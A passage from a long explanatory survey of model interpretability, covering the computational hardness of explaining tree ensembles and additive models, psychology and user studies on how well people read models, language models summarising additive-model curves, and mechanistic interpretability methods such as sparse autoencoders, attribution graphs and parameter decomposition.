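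Some models without a vote have the same difficulty. Ordyniak and colleagues proved that even a minimal sufficient reason is hard to find in a single decision set whose rules have at most three conditions each. Each rule is easy to read, but a program has to work out which patients the rules cover together. For example, "alert if x1 and x2", "alert if not x1" and "alert if not x2" together cover every patient, although no single rule does. This problem doesn't arise in a decision tree because its paths never overlap. Ordyniak and colleagues conclude that how a model organises its decisions can matter more than how simple its rules look.

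### Two linear models or a few large trees

Tree ensembles become easier to explain when they have fewer members, but an ensemble of just two linear models is still hard to explain. Bassan and colleagues show this with the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

Suppose four yes-or-no inputs determine which of the numbers 4, 7, 9 and 14 to include in a total. One linear model votes yes if the total is below 20, and the other if it is above 20. Bassan and colleagues count a tie as a yes, so this ensemble outputs no only if the total is exactly 20, as it is for 4 + 7 + 9. Each model is as readable as the hospital formula, but a person who wants to know whether the ensemble can output no has to work out whether any selection of the numbers adds up to exactly 20, which is the subset-sum problem. With 60 numbers, there are about 10^18 possible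 selections.

This example is hard only if the numbers have many digits. With small whole numbers, many selections have the same total, and a program can keep a list of the possible totals. Two linear models with coarsely rounded weights should therefore be much easier to analyze than the general result suggests.

Trees are different because a program can merge a few of them into one. Ordyniak and colleagues describe a method that attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third tree to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf gets the majority prediction of the leaves along its path. The three one-test trees become a tree with 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 leaves. The path for (1, 1, 0) has three conditions, and the usual method for single trees shows that the condition on x3 is unnecessary.

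Combining k trees with m leaves each produces a single tree with up to m^k leaves. When k is fixed, m^k is polynomial in m, so this method answers four of the five questions in polynomial time. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is already hard for one tree, although a minimal one, from which no feature can be removed, is easy to find.

The number of trees matters far more than their size. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each merge into one tree with at most 10^9 leaves, while 300 trees with 10 leaves each could need 10^300, even though both ensembles have 3,000 leaves in total. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise using fewer, deeper trees if explanations matter. This makes explanations easier to compute, but it may not make them easier for a person to understand, since the depth of the relevant leaf mattered most in the survey by Piltaver and colleagues.

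### Hard questions about readable curves

An additive model also combines simple parts, and its curves may all be easy to read. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz compared splines, neural networks and boosted trees as ways to represent the curves. They found that how hard it is to answer a question about the model depends on this choice, the model's inputs and the question.

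| Inputs | Curves | Sufficient reasons and smallest changes | Can this input ever alter a decision? | Share of cases with a given decision | Shapley values for a numerical prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short list of possible values | Any kind | Easy | Hard | Hard, unless the numbers in the model are small and whole | Easy |
| Very many separate values | Splines | Easy | Hard | Hard | Easy |
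| Continuous | Splines | Easy | Easy | Hard | Easy |
| Very many separate values, or continuous | Neural networks or boosted trees | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Checking a sufficient reason is easy if a program can find the lowest and highest points of each curve. Suppose a model recommends admission when a patient's total score is at least zero. To check whether the patient's age and blood pressure guarantee that recommendation, the program keeps their contributions and sets every other input to the value with the lowest contribution. If the total is still at least zero, the model will recommend admission whatever values the other inputs take.

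For an input with ten possible values, the program can look up the lowest contribution in a list. For a spline, it can calculate the lowest point from the simple polynomial pieces that make up the curve. But a neural network with a single input can produce a curve with a huge number of narrow dips, and no known efficient method always finds the lowest one. A plot of such a curve could miss the lowest dip and look smooth.

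The result for boosted trees is harder to reconcile with how people normally use these models. If every test compares one input with a threshold, the combined curve has at most one more step than there are thresholds, so a program can check every step. The difficulty should therefore not affect the sufficient reasons of an explainable boosting machine without interaction terms. The analysis does not cover machines with interaction terms.

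Other questions are hard even when every curve is a simple step, such as whether a given sign can ever change the decision. Suppose three signs are worth 10, 20 and 40 points, a fourth is worth 3, and the hospital sends an alert at 25 points. The first three signs always add up to a multiple of ten, so the fourth can raise a score from 20 to 23 but never from below 25 to 25 or more. Its graph shows a clear effect on the score, yet it never changes a decision. To check this with 60 signs and irregular scores, someone would have to search for a combination of the other signs that falls just short of the threshold, which is much like the subset-sum problem.

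The final yes-or-no step causes this difficulty. Without it, each input's effect on the total is its own contribution. If age and blood pressure are independent, the Shapley value of age in the hospital formula is the contribution of the patient's age minus the average contribution of age. If the hospital uses the formula only to decide whether a stay will exceed seven days, the Shapley value of age for that decision also depends on how often the other inputs bring patients close to the limit.

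Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz suggest two remedies. Dividing continuous inputs into a few bands makes the first and last questions in the table easy, and rounding the model's numbers can make counting manageable. But if a developer does either after training, the answers are exact only for the simplified model, which may classify some borderline patients differently from the original.

### Easy for a computer, easy for a person

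A proof of NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the ensembles people train are difficult. The dinner ensemble was built only to encode a puzzle, and five of its 13 trees give the same output for every input. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for properties that better predict difficulty in practice.

Exact explanations are also possible for some ensembles despite the theorems. Bassan and colleagues point to research that translates tree ensembles into logical formulas or optimisation problems and gives these to general-purpose solvers. These can rule out large groups of cases at once, so they often don't have to try every combination. For a model with 15 yes-or-no inputs, a computer can try all 32,768 combinations in a moment. Conversely, a polynomial-time method can be too slow to use, as the merged tree with a billion leaves shows.

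The measure also depends on the choice of questions. If a bank only has to tell customers what would have changed its decision, it has no reason to prefer a tree to a linear model, since both make that question easy to answer. If it also wants to know what share of similar customers it accepts, the tree has an advantage. Barceló and colleagues see this dependence as a weakness, but comparing models question by question may be more useful to an organisation that knows which explanations it owes people.

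The measure does not depend on what the inputs mean, so a model whose columns have names such as "V17" can score as well as one that doctors understand. A linear model with 10,000 inputs also counts as interpretable, although its smallest sufficient reason might list 4,000 of them. Barceló and colleagues claim only to have compared a formal notion of interpretability with common beliefs about it, not to have captured what people mean by the word.

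The theorems matter most to people who can't combine an ensemble's members themselves and so rely on a program to explain it. If an exact search takes too long, the program has to stop early or approximate. It may then give a doctor a reason that is longer than necessary, or one that fails for some patients. The doctor could not easily detect either problem by reading the trees one by one.

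## How many parts and relations a person can follow

A doctor who could combine an ensemble's trees in their head would not need a program to explain its votes. Psychologists have measured how much people can combine mentally, and computer scientists have tested how well people use models whose parts they can see. Their studies measure three abilities: predicting what a model will output, noticing when the output is wrong, and making better decisions with the model's help. People can be good at one of these and poor at another.

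### Interactions among four variables

In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) asked 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science to interpret bar charts. All had experience with this kind of data. The charts showed invented results on everyday topics, such as which cakes people like, and the participants had to complete a written description to match the chart.

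Each variable had only two values. The ratings below, also invented, show what the participants had to work out.

| Cake | Fresh | Frozen | Preference for fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chocolate | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Plain carrot | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Iced chocolate | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Iced carrot | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Among plain cakes, the preference for fresh ones is 2 points stronger for carrot than for chocolate, which is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. Among iced cakes, it is 3 points stronger. The 1-point gap between these figures is a three-way interaction. If the gap differed between children and adults, there would be a four-way interaction, and the chart would need 16 bars.

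A chart of a higher-order interaction usually has more bars and a longer description, so people might do worse just because there is more to read. To rule this out, the researchers compared one three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions. Both tasks had 8 bars and about the same amount of text. They compared a four-way interaction with two three-way interactions in the same way. A person can finish one of two separate problems and forget it before starting the next, but in a single larger interaction they have to relate the two halves of the chart to each other. Any extra difficulty therefore comes from having to relate them.

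Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction the participants did no better than chance. Halford, Baker and colleagues concluded that people can process about four variables at most. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a press release about the study, quotes a comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". In the release, Halford warned that an overloaded worker may switch to a simplified version of the task that leaves out some of its aspects. Someone reading a model could do the same by treating an interaction as a sum of main effects.

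The study was small, and its participants were used to reading such data, so other people might do worse. Anyone with pen and paper can calculate a five-way interaction from 32 bars by doing 31 subtractions, each with two numbers, but they might still be unable to say what the result means. The limit therefore applies to what people can grasp at once more than to what they can calculate.

The number four also depends on what counts as one variable. The descriptions encouraged readers to treat the preference for fresh over frozen cakes as a single variable. Without this grouping, the three-way interaction relates four variables: freshness, flavour, icing and the rating. People also can't always handle fewer than four. In the experiments on explaining away, students misjudged how two causes compete to explain one effect.

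### Many steps or many relations

*Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, by Halford, Wilson and Phillips, presents the theory behind the study. According to this theory, the difficulty of a task depends on how many variables a person has to relate at once in its hardest step. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each is easy. A much shorter problem can be harder, such as "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" (The answer is Wednesday.) The parts of this problem are hard to use until the reader has worked out how they fit together.

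People cope with complicated relations by splitting them into steps or by grouping several variables into one. *Planning Following Stroke* illustrates grouping with speed, which is distance divided by time. A speedometer shows speed as a single number, which is enough for a driver who only wants the current speed. But nobody can tell from the dial alone how the speed would change if the same journey took longer.

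The total number of variables can be a poor guide to difficulty when people can deal with them one at a time. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* makes this argument about experiments in which people control a simulated system, because they usually adjust its inputs one after another. To add up the 46 contributions in the pneumonia model, a reader needs only the running total and the next contribution.

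The order of an interaction can mislead for the same reason. Parity with 30 inputs is an interaction of order 30, yet a person can compute it one input at a time. The limit of about four matters for interactions that have no such shortcut, such as the arbitrary preferences in the cake charts.

*Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* reports an experiment that varied the number of steps in a puzzle separately from the number of relations to combine. In each puzzle, 215 students had up to 12 seconds to work out which shape belonged in a marked cell of a four-by-four grid, where each of four shapes appears once in every row and column. They were right 96% of the time when one row or column was enough, 90% when they had to combine a row with a column, and 60% when they had to combine several rows and columns. A second step added about 2.5 seconds but had no significant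 effect on accuracy.

In another experiment in the same paper, students had unlimited time to put letters in order using statements about how the letters related to one another. The more complex problems took 63% longer, but the average score fell only from 9.66 to 9.52 out of 10. With enough time, people can probably split many relations into manageable steps, so the limit is less strict than the results for five-way interactions suggest.

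### Running a model by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested whether people can simulate models that researchers call interpretable. They recruited 1,000 people online and gave each a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The models used two to five inputs with names such as "a" and "b", so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge. A trial run had shown that ten inputs would take too long.

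The participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet that told them what to multiply and add. They first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one case. Then one input changed slightly, and they had to give the new answer without space to redo the calculation. The researchers analysed the 930 people who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had tried their best.

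| Correct answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) | 50% |
| Changed case | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) | 50% |
| Both cases | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) | 25% |

Guessing inflates these results. If everyone who couldn't work out the original case guessed, only about 54% of people simulated the tree, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the neural network. On the changed case, answers for the neural network were not significantly better than guessing.

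Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs for each prediction. In a tree, every test takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the node is a leaf and choosing a branch. The final leaf takes two more, so a path with d tests needs 3d + 2 operations, or 17 for five tests. People took longer as the count rose. For trees, they also made more mistakes, which fits the survey by Piltaver and colleagues, in which leaf depth was important. Accuracy showed no clear trend for the other two models.

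The researchers suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. But only the neural networks needed that many, so the difficulty could come from the type of model rather than the number of operations. Some people spent over half an hour simulating one of these networks.

The format probably mattered too. Following a tree requires only comparisons, while the worksheets required multiplying decimals. The logistic-regression worksheet also asked people to convert the total into a probability and answer yes if the probability was at least 50%. Anyone who understood the formula could skip the conversion, because the probability is at least 50% exactly when the total is zero or more. Some people who understood the model may therefore have answered wrongly because of arithmetic mistakes, and others may have reached the right answer by filling in the blanks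 without understanding it.

### Longer rules and new concepts

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied which kinds of complexity slow people down when they read a decision set. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed a practice test. The rules described which meals or medicines suited various aliens, so that participants could not use what they already knew. Each participant predicted recommendations, checked recommendations that the researchers supplied, and judged whether changing one fact would alter the result.

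| Change to the decision set | Extra time per correct answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | About 1 second |
| One more item in each line's outcome | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept | About 6 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, not statistically significant |

Going from two lines to ten therefore added about 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24. Part of this difference comes from the design, because readers could skip lines that didn't apply but needed every new concept to answer.

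A new concept was a combination of conditions that appeared in several rules. The researchers either repeated the combination each time or named it and defined it once at the top. Naming the concepts shortened the rules, but people took 8 to 13 seconds longer to answer. A name like "high blood pressure" saves effort for people who already know what it means, but these readers had to look up every new name. A developer who shortens a model by inventing intermediate concepts could therefore make it harder to use, at least at first.

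None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people could take more time on harder decision sets. The practice test also removed those who found the task hardest. The results show that capable readers can handle ten lines, but they don't show where accuracy would start to fall.

The type of question mattered more. In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a changed fact than to predict a recommendation, and their odds of answering correctly were about four to five times lower. Someone who can work out what a model recommends for one patient may therefore be much worse at saying what would have changed the recommendation.

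### Visible weights and missed mistakes

The aliens had no true preferences, so participants could not discover that a rule was wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured all three abilities in four experiments, in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

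Some people had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so differences between the groups came mainly from how the researchers presented the model.

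In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two-input model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions. People who could see all eight weights were the worst, even compared with those who saw no weights.

Being able to predict the model did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people who saw two weights followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with hidden weights. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because the model alone was more accurate than people using it. People made better estimates with a model than without one, but among those with a model, the people who saw eight weights made the largest errors.

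To test whether people notice mistakes, the researchers used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the second and third raised the predicted price by $700,000, far too much for such a small home. People who could see this weight, which explained the mistake, corrected the prediction less on average than people who could not see it.

| Experiment | Participants | Main difference in the design | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting mistakes |
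|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | People corrected less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | People corrected less without the warning; no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the unusual apartment. People may also have based their own estimates on the model's inflated price, which they had just worked out. The fourth experiment did not ask them to guess the model's prediction, and the effect remained, which supports the first explanation. Two easy fixes are for a program to flag unusual cases, or for a hospital to ask doctors for their own estimate before showing them the model's.

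These participants were members of the public, not property experts, and they used one kind of model for one task. The visible weights also helped the researchers, who saw that the model overweighted bathrooms and used this to design apartments it would get wrong. Reading the parts can help someone looking for a model's weaknesses, even if it distracts someone judging one case after another.

Showing fewer inputs in an explanation doesn't seem to help people tell which model is more accurate. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports no evidence that the number of inputs made a difference. The estimated effect was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06.

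### Data scientists and additive models

Experts might do better than members of the public, especially with tools made for their work. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicted who earned over $50,000 a year. Six worked with an explainable boosting machine and its curves, and five worked with a large tree ensemble and SHAP, a tool that explains predictions with Shapley values.

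The researchers built common problems into the data and the task, and asked questions that should have led the participants to each one. They counted a problem as found if someone expressed any confusion or suspicion about it.

| Problem | Data scientists who found it |
|---|---|
| The data came from 1994 and might be out of date | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
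| Someone had replaced missing ages with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two inputs recorded the same facts about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

On average, people found about 2.5 of the six problems. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

The replaced ages all belonged to high earners, so the model's predictions peaked sharply at 38. One data scientist who saw the peak on the additive model's curve said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". This person had read the graph correctly but took the peak as a fact about incomes rather than a sign of faulty data. The duplicated education inputs are an extreme case of concurvity, and most participants overlooked the problem even when asked about both inputs.

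Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. Those who used the additive model answered more questions about the graphs correctly than those who used SHAP, and found the task less demanding. This supports the claim that curves are relatively easy to read, although the two groups also had different underlying models.

In the same survey, only 1.9% of participants accurately explained what the score on a curve or the corresponding SHAP graph stood for, and nearly half did not understand it at all. Someone can read a curve correctly, for example by finding its highest point, without knowing that its height is a contribution in log-odds. The study of kinks would not have detected this problem because it measured only perceived effort.

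The researchers gave some participants nonsensical explanations, swapping the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model, especially if they were using the additive one, but they did not rate it significantly less ready for use. Across the survey, only 18.3% of participants gave low ratings for readiness. People with more experience read the graphs more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use.

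A newer study, which Kaur also co-wrote, suggests that people who read explanations with similar accuracy can differ in how cautiously they use them. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists using SHAP to study data about Titanic passengers. On ten multiple-choice questions, the novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%. The difference is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points, so it isn't evidence that novices read better. Novices explored all the graphs and tended to let them guide the analysis, which risked relying on them too much, while experts started from their own hypotheses and consulted the graphs selectively, which made them more critical but less flexible.

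The 2026 study did not use an additive model, so it does not overturn the earlier findings about such models. The recent studies of trees and Bayesian networks by Qian, Babakov and Deng and their colleagues did not test whether reading a model's parts leads to better decisions, so the large experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues remain stronger evidence on that question.

### When a language model reads the parts

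Naqvi and colleagues had to replace their first group of recruits. Most had scored highly on a test of AI knowledge but knew much less when interviewed, and they were using generative AI during the study. Unless researchers prevent such use, future experiments on reading models may measure what people can do with a language model's help. Many people may also read models with such help in practice.

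An additive model is well suited to being explained by a language model because a program can write each curve as a list of numbers. Lengerich, Bordt and others developed this approach in 2023 and 2024. The language model describes one curve at a time and then combines the descriptions, so the whole additive model never has to fit into a single request. The language model can go through all 3,956 inputs of the model for hospital readmissions, which no doctor would do, and look for patterns that contradict medical knowledge.

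The doctor then reads a summary instead of the curves. In Halford, Wilson and Phillips's terms, the summary groups many variables into a few and hides how they relate, as a speedometer hides the relation between distance and time. A doctor who reads that the risk of death rises with age can't tell whether the curve rises steadily or jumps at 85, and still has several things to check.

The doctor needs to know that the descriptions match the curves. A program can test a specific claim, such as "the risk is highest at 86", against the stored numbers. For vaguer claims, the doctor can compare a random sample of curves with their descriptions. If 5% of the descriptions are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The doctor must still recognise the error, and a small sample can easily miss a single dangerous mistake, such as a wrong description of the asthma curve.

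A correct description can come with a wrong explanation. A language model could accept the peak at age 38, as the data scientist did, and invent a plausible reason for it, such as careers peaking at that age. The curve cannot show whether this reason is true. Someone has to check the original records, count the people who are exactly 38 and find out how the missing values were filled in.

Reading curves one at a time also hides the dependence between them. Accurate descriptions of the two education curves could still suggest that each input has its own modest effect. A language model can detect the overlap only if it is given the correlations between the inputs as well as the curves, or several equally good models to compare. The doctor should therefore ask what information the language model had.

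A language model may be able to work out and summarize higher-order interactions that a person can't hold in mind. A doctor can't check such a summary by picturing a five-way interaction, but they can ask for predictions that follow from it and run the original model on those cases. If, according to the summary, a drug helps only patients with a certain combination of four conditions, the doctor can run the model on all 16 combinations of the four and vary the other inputs to see whether the pattern holds. This tests whether the summary predicts the original model's output. Only data on real patients can show whether that model is right about the drug.

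Some claims are much easier to disprove than to confirm. Suppose a language model reports that the hospital's model never predicts a shorter stay for a patient merely because that patient is older. One counterexample refutes this claim. In an additive model without interactions, the doctor can confirm it by checking that the age curve never falls. In a model that combines the votes of many trees, confirming it may require an exact search through a huge number of combinations, even if the language model has read every tree.

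## Neural networks: parts that must be found after training

The language models that can help a doctor understand another model are neural networks, whose own parts are much harder to understand. A neural network consists of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A person can check one of these calculations with pen and paper, but a typical activation has no obvious meaning, and neither does a weight of 0.31 between two neurons. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues therefore judged that networks with several layers meet none of their three levels of transparency.

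Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find meaningful parts after training and work out how these parts produce the network's behaviour. Most of their recent work concerns transformers, the networks used in today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Each layer adds to the numbers in these lists. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and blocks of neurons process each token's list separately. After the last layer, the last token's list determines the probabilities for the next token.

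### More learned features than neurons

A learned feature is a pattern that a network represents internally, such as "this text is about dogs". Some neurons respond to more than one feature, so a person can't label every neuron with a single feature. For example, in an early image model called InceptionV1, researchers found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They called such neurons polysemantic, which means "having several meanings".

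The leading explanation has been superposition, the subject of the 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network in superposition stores more learned features than it has neurons, by representing each feature as a combination of activations rather than as a single neuron. For example, two neurons can store three features if "dog" is the pair (1, 0), "car" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "music" is (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows from the origin, these pairs are equally spaced around a circle. To recover a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's pair, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero.

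| What the text is about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered "dog" | Recovered "car" | Recovered "music" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Music | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dogs and cars | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three topics, so its activation alone can't distinguish cars from music. The network can still recover each topic perfectly when it occurs alone. If each topic occurs in 1% of texts, independently of the others, only about 3 texts in 10,000 contain more than one, so adding the third feature rarely causes errors. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an introduction for general readers, gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more arrows that barely overlap.

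A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a network uses superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. If a network with two neurons represents "dog" as (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1), both neurons respond to both topics, even though each topic could have its own neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders

If learned features are combinations of activations, a program can search for those combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the activations x at one place in the original network as

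x = b + f1(x) × d1 + f2(x) × d2 + … + fm(x) × dm + error.

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction (a list of numbers like the pair for "dog"), and each f is a strength of zero or more that depends on the text. The collection of directions is called a dictionary, and it usually contains many more directions than the layer has neurons. The program adjusts the directions and strengths to minimise

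(size of the error)² + λ × (f1 + f2 + … + fm),

averaged over a large amount of text. The second term is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features should be active on any token. A person, or more often another language model, then looks at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and writes a label for it.

In the example with two neurons, a good dictionary has three directions. The autoencoder represents a text about dogs as 1 × "dog" with no error. If it finds strengths by the same rule as the table, it represents a text about dogs and cars as half a unit of each. This gives (0.25, 0.43), and the error is as large as this reconstruction.

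Sparse autoencoders were a breakthrough in 2023, when researchers at Anthropic used them on a tiny language model. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, because the person rating it couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did. But many of the features the autoencoders learned had clear labels, and one seemed to stand for God.

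The method worked less well on large models, partly because of the error term. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test in which researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training. Someone who read all 16 million labels could still miss much of what that layer contributes.

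The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary adds features that a smaller one missed, and it also splits existing features into narrower ones. The penalty encourages this splitting. Suppose a network represents a dog as 1 unit in an "animal" direction plus 0.5 units in a "dog" direction at right angles to it. With one feature for each direction, the strengths add up to 1.5. A single feature that points in the combined direction needs a strength of only √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12, so the program will use it if the dictionary has room. The "animal" feature then stays at zero for dogs, and its label becomes wrong. An even larger dictionary may have a feature for each breed. This is another case of non-identifiability, because nothing in the network shows which dictionary is the right one.

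Some learned features may not be straight directions. According to *the world inside neural networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, networks represent the days of the week as a loop. An autoencoder can give each day its own feature, but a list of seven features doesn't show that Sunday comes between Saturday and Monday.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the disappointment that followed in 2024 and 2025. Different teams that mapped the same model got different results, and features turned out to be vaguer than their labels. A "God" feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. On practical tasks, such as detecting lies, the features generally did no better than simpler methods. Researchers haven't given up on the method, though. Anthropic's *Circuits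 Updates* (2026) still describes sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool and reports work on a new version.

### From features to one answer

Labelled features show what a network represents at each point, but not how it gets from one point to the next. Counting the possible routes shows how large this problem is. Consider a transformer that has attention heads but no blocks of neurons, with 12 layers of 12 heads each. At every layer, information can pass through one of the 12 heads or skip the layer, which makes 13 choices. With 12 layers, there are

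13^12 = 23,298,085,122,481

routes from the first layer to the output, or about 23 trillion. If a program holds fixed which tokens each head copies from, the model's output is exactly the sum of one term per route. A person can read this model as an additive model, but one with 23 trillion terms. Only 144 of the routes use a single head and 9,504 use two, while almost 9 trillion use a head in every layer. Most of the terms may be negligible, but a reader has to find out which.

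An attribution graph avoids this problem by explaining one answer at a time. To build one, a program first replaces each block of neurons with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the block's output from its input by means of a few learned features. Each feature active on the given text becomes a node in a diagram. An arrow from one feature to another shows

contribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight between the two.

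Suppose a model completes "The opposite of hot is" with "cold". A feature for "opposite" has a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.5 towards a "cold" feature, so it contributes 1.5. A feature for "hot" has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.4, so it contributes 0.8. If the transcoders' errors contribute another 0.6, the "cold" feature's total input is 2.9. The graph accounts sensibly for the answer, but about a fifth of that total comes from error that nobody can label.

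Attribution graphs have limits besides this error. Different sentences activate different features, so researchers have to build a new graph for each sentence. The graphs also hold attention fixed, so they don't explain why a head copied from one token rather than another, which may be the most interesting part of the answer. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

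The graphs are also large. Bushnaq and colleagues, who build them from a different kind of part, found an average of 205 active parts per token in a small language model. At that rate, the graph for a 100-token text would have about 20,500 nodes and up to 210 million pairs that an arrow could connect. The program has to remove all but the strongest arrows to make the graph readable, but many weak influences can together matter as much as a strong one.

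In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that such methods replace complicated calculations with simpler ones that people only partly understand, so a neat graph may partly reflect the replacement rather than the model. Bushnaq and colleagues add that it is hard to trace these explanations back to the network's own weights. Someone who wants to change the model's behaviour therefore doesn't know which weights to edit, and can't easily predict what the model will do with different kinds of text.

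### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights instead of the activations. The weights between two layers form a table of numbers, called a matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues write each matrix W as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ U1V1ᵀ + U2V2ᵀ + … + UcVcᵀ,

where each U and V is a list of numbers. A piece, which they call a subcomponent, measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction V, and adds that multiple of U to the output. If the activations are at right angles to V, the piece does nothing.

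There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. For example, a matrix that turns (x1, x2) into (2x1, 2x2) can be split into one piece that doubles x1 and another that doubles x2. It can also be split into a piece that adds x1 + x2 to both outputs and a piece that adds x1 − x2 to the first output and subtracts it from the second. Both versions give the same result for every input. But if x1 and x2 are rarely both nonzero, the first version usually needs only one piece at a time, while the second needs both. Bushnaq and colleagues use this kind of difference to choose between decompositions. Their program searches for pieces that add up to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and are each needed on as few tokens as possible.

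A helper network estimates how much each piece matters on each token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential). The program then weakens or removes the unneeded pieces in many combinations and checks that the model's output stays nearly the same. Removing them all at once would be too easy a test, because their effects can cancel out. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, although each has a large effect. These pieces resemble the two blood-pressure columns whose weights partly cancelled out. Under the stricter test, which also removes one without the other, both count as needed. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the program picks some at random and searches for the most damaging ones.

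The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the tables that convert between tokens and numbers, which contain more than half of the parameters, and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces. Only about 10,000 of these did anything, and processing a token took 205 of them on average, or 2.1%. Many were readable; for instance, two pieces together detect "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". Some calculations were spread across several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would have revealed only fragments of them. The researchers also edited the model's predictions about emotions by hand, as a first demonstration that knowing the pieces helps people change the model.

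To measure what the decomposition misses, researchers compared the model's next-token prediction loss with and without the supposedly unneeded pieces. They then found the point in the original training at which the model had the same loss as the trained model without those pieces.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
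| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

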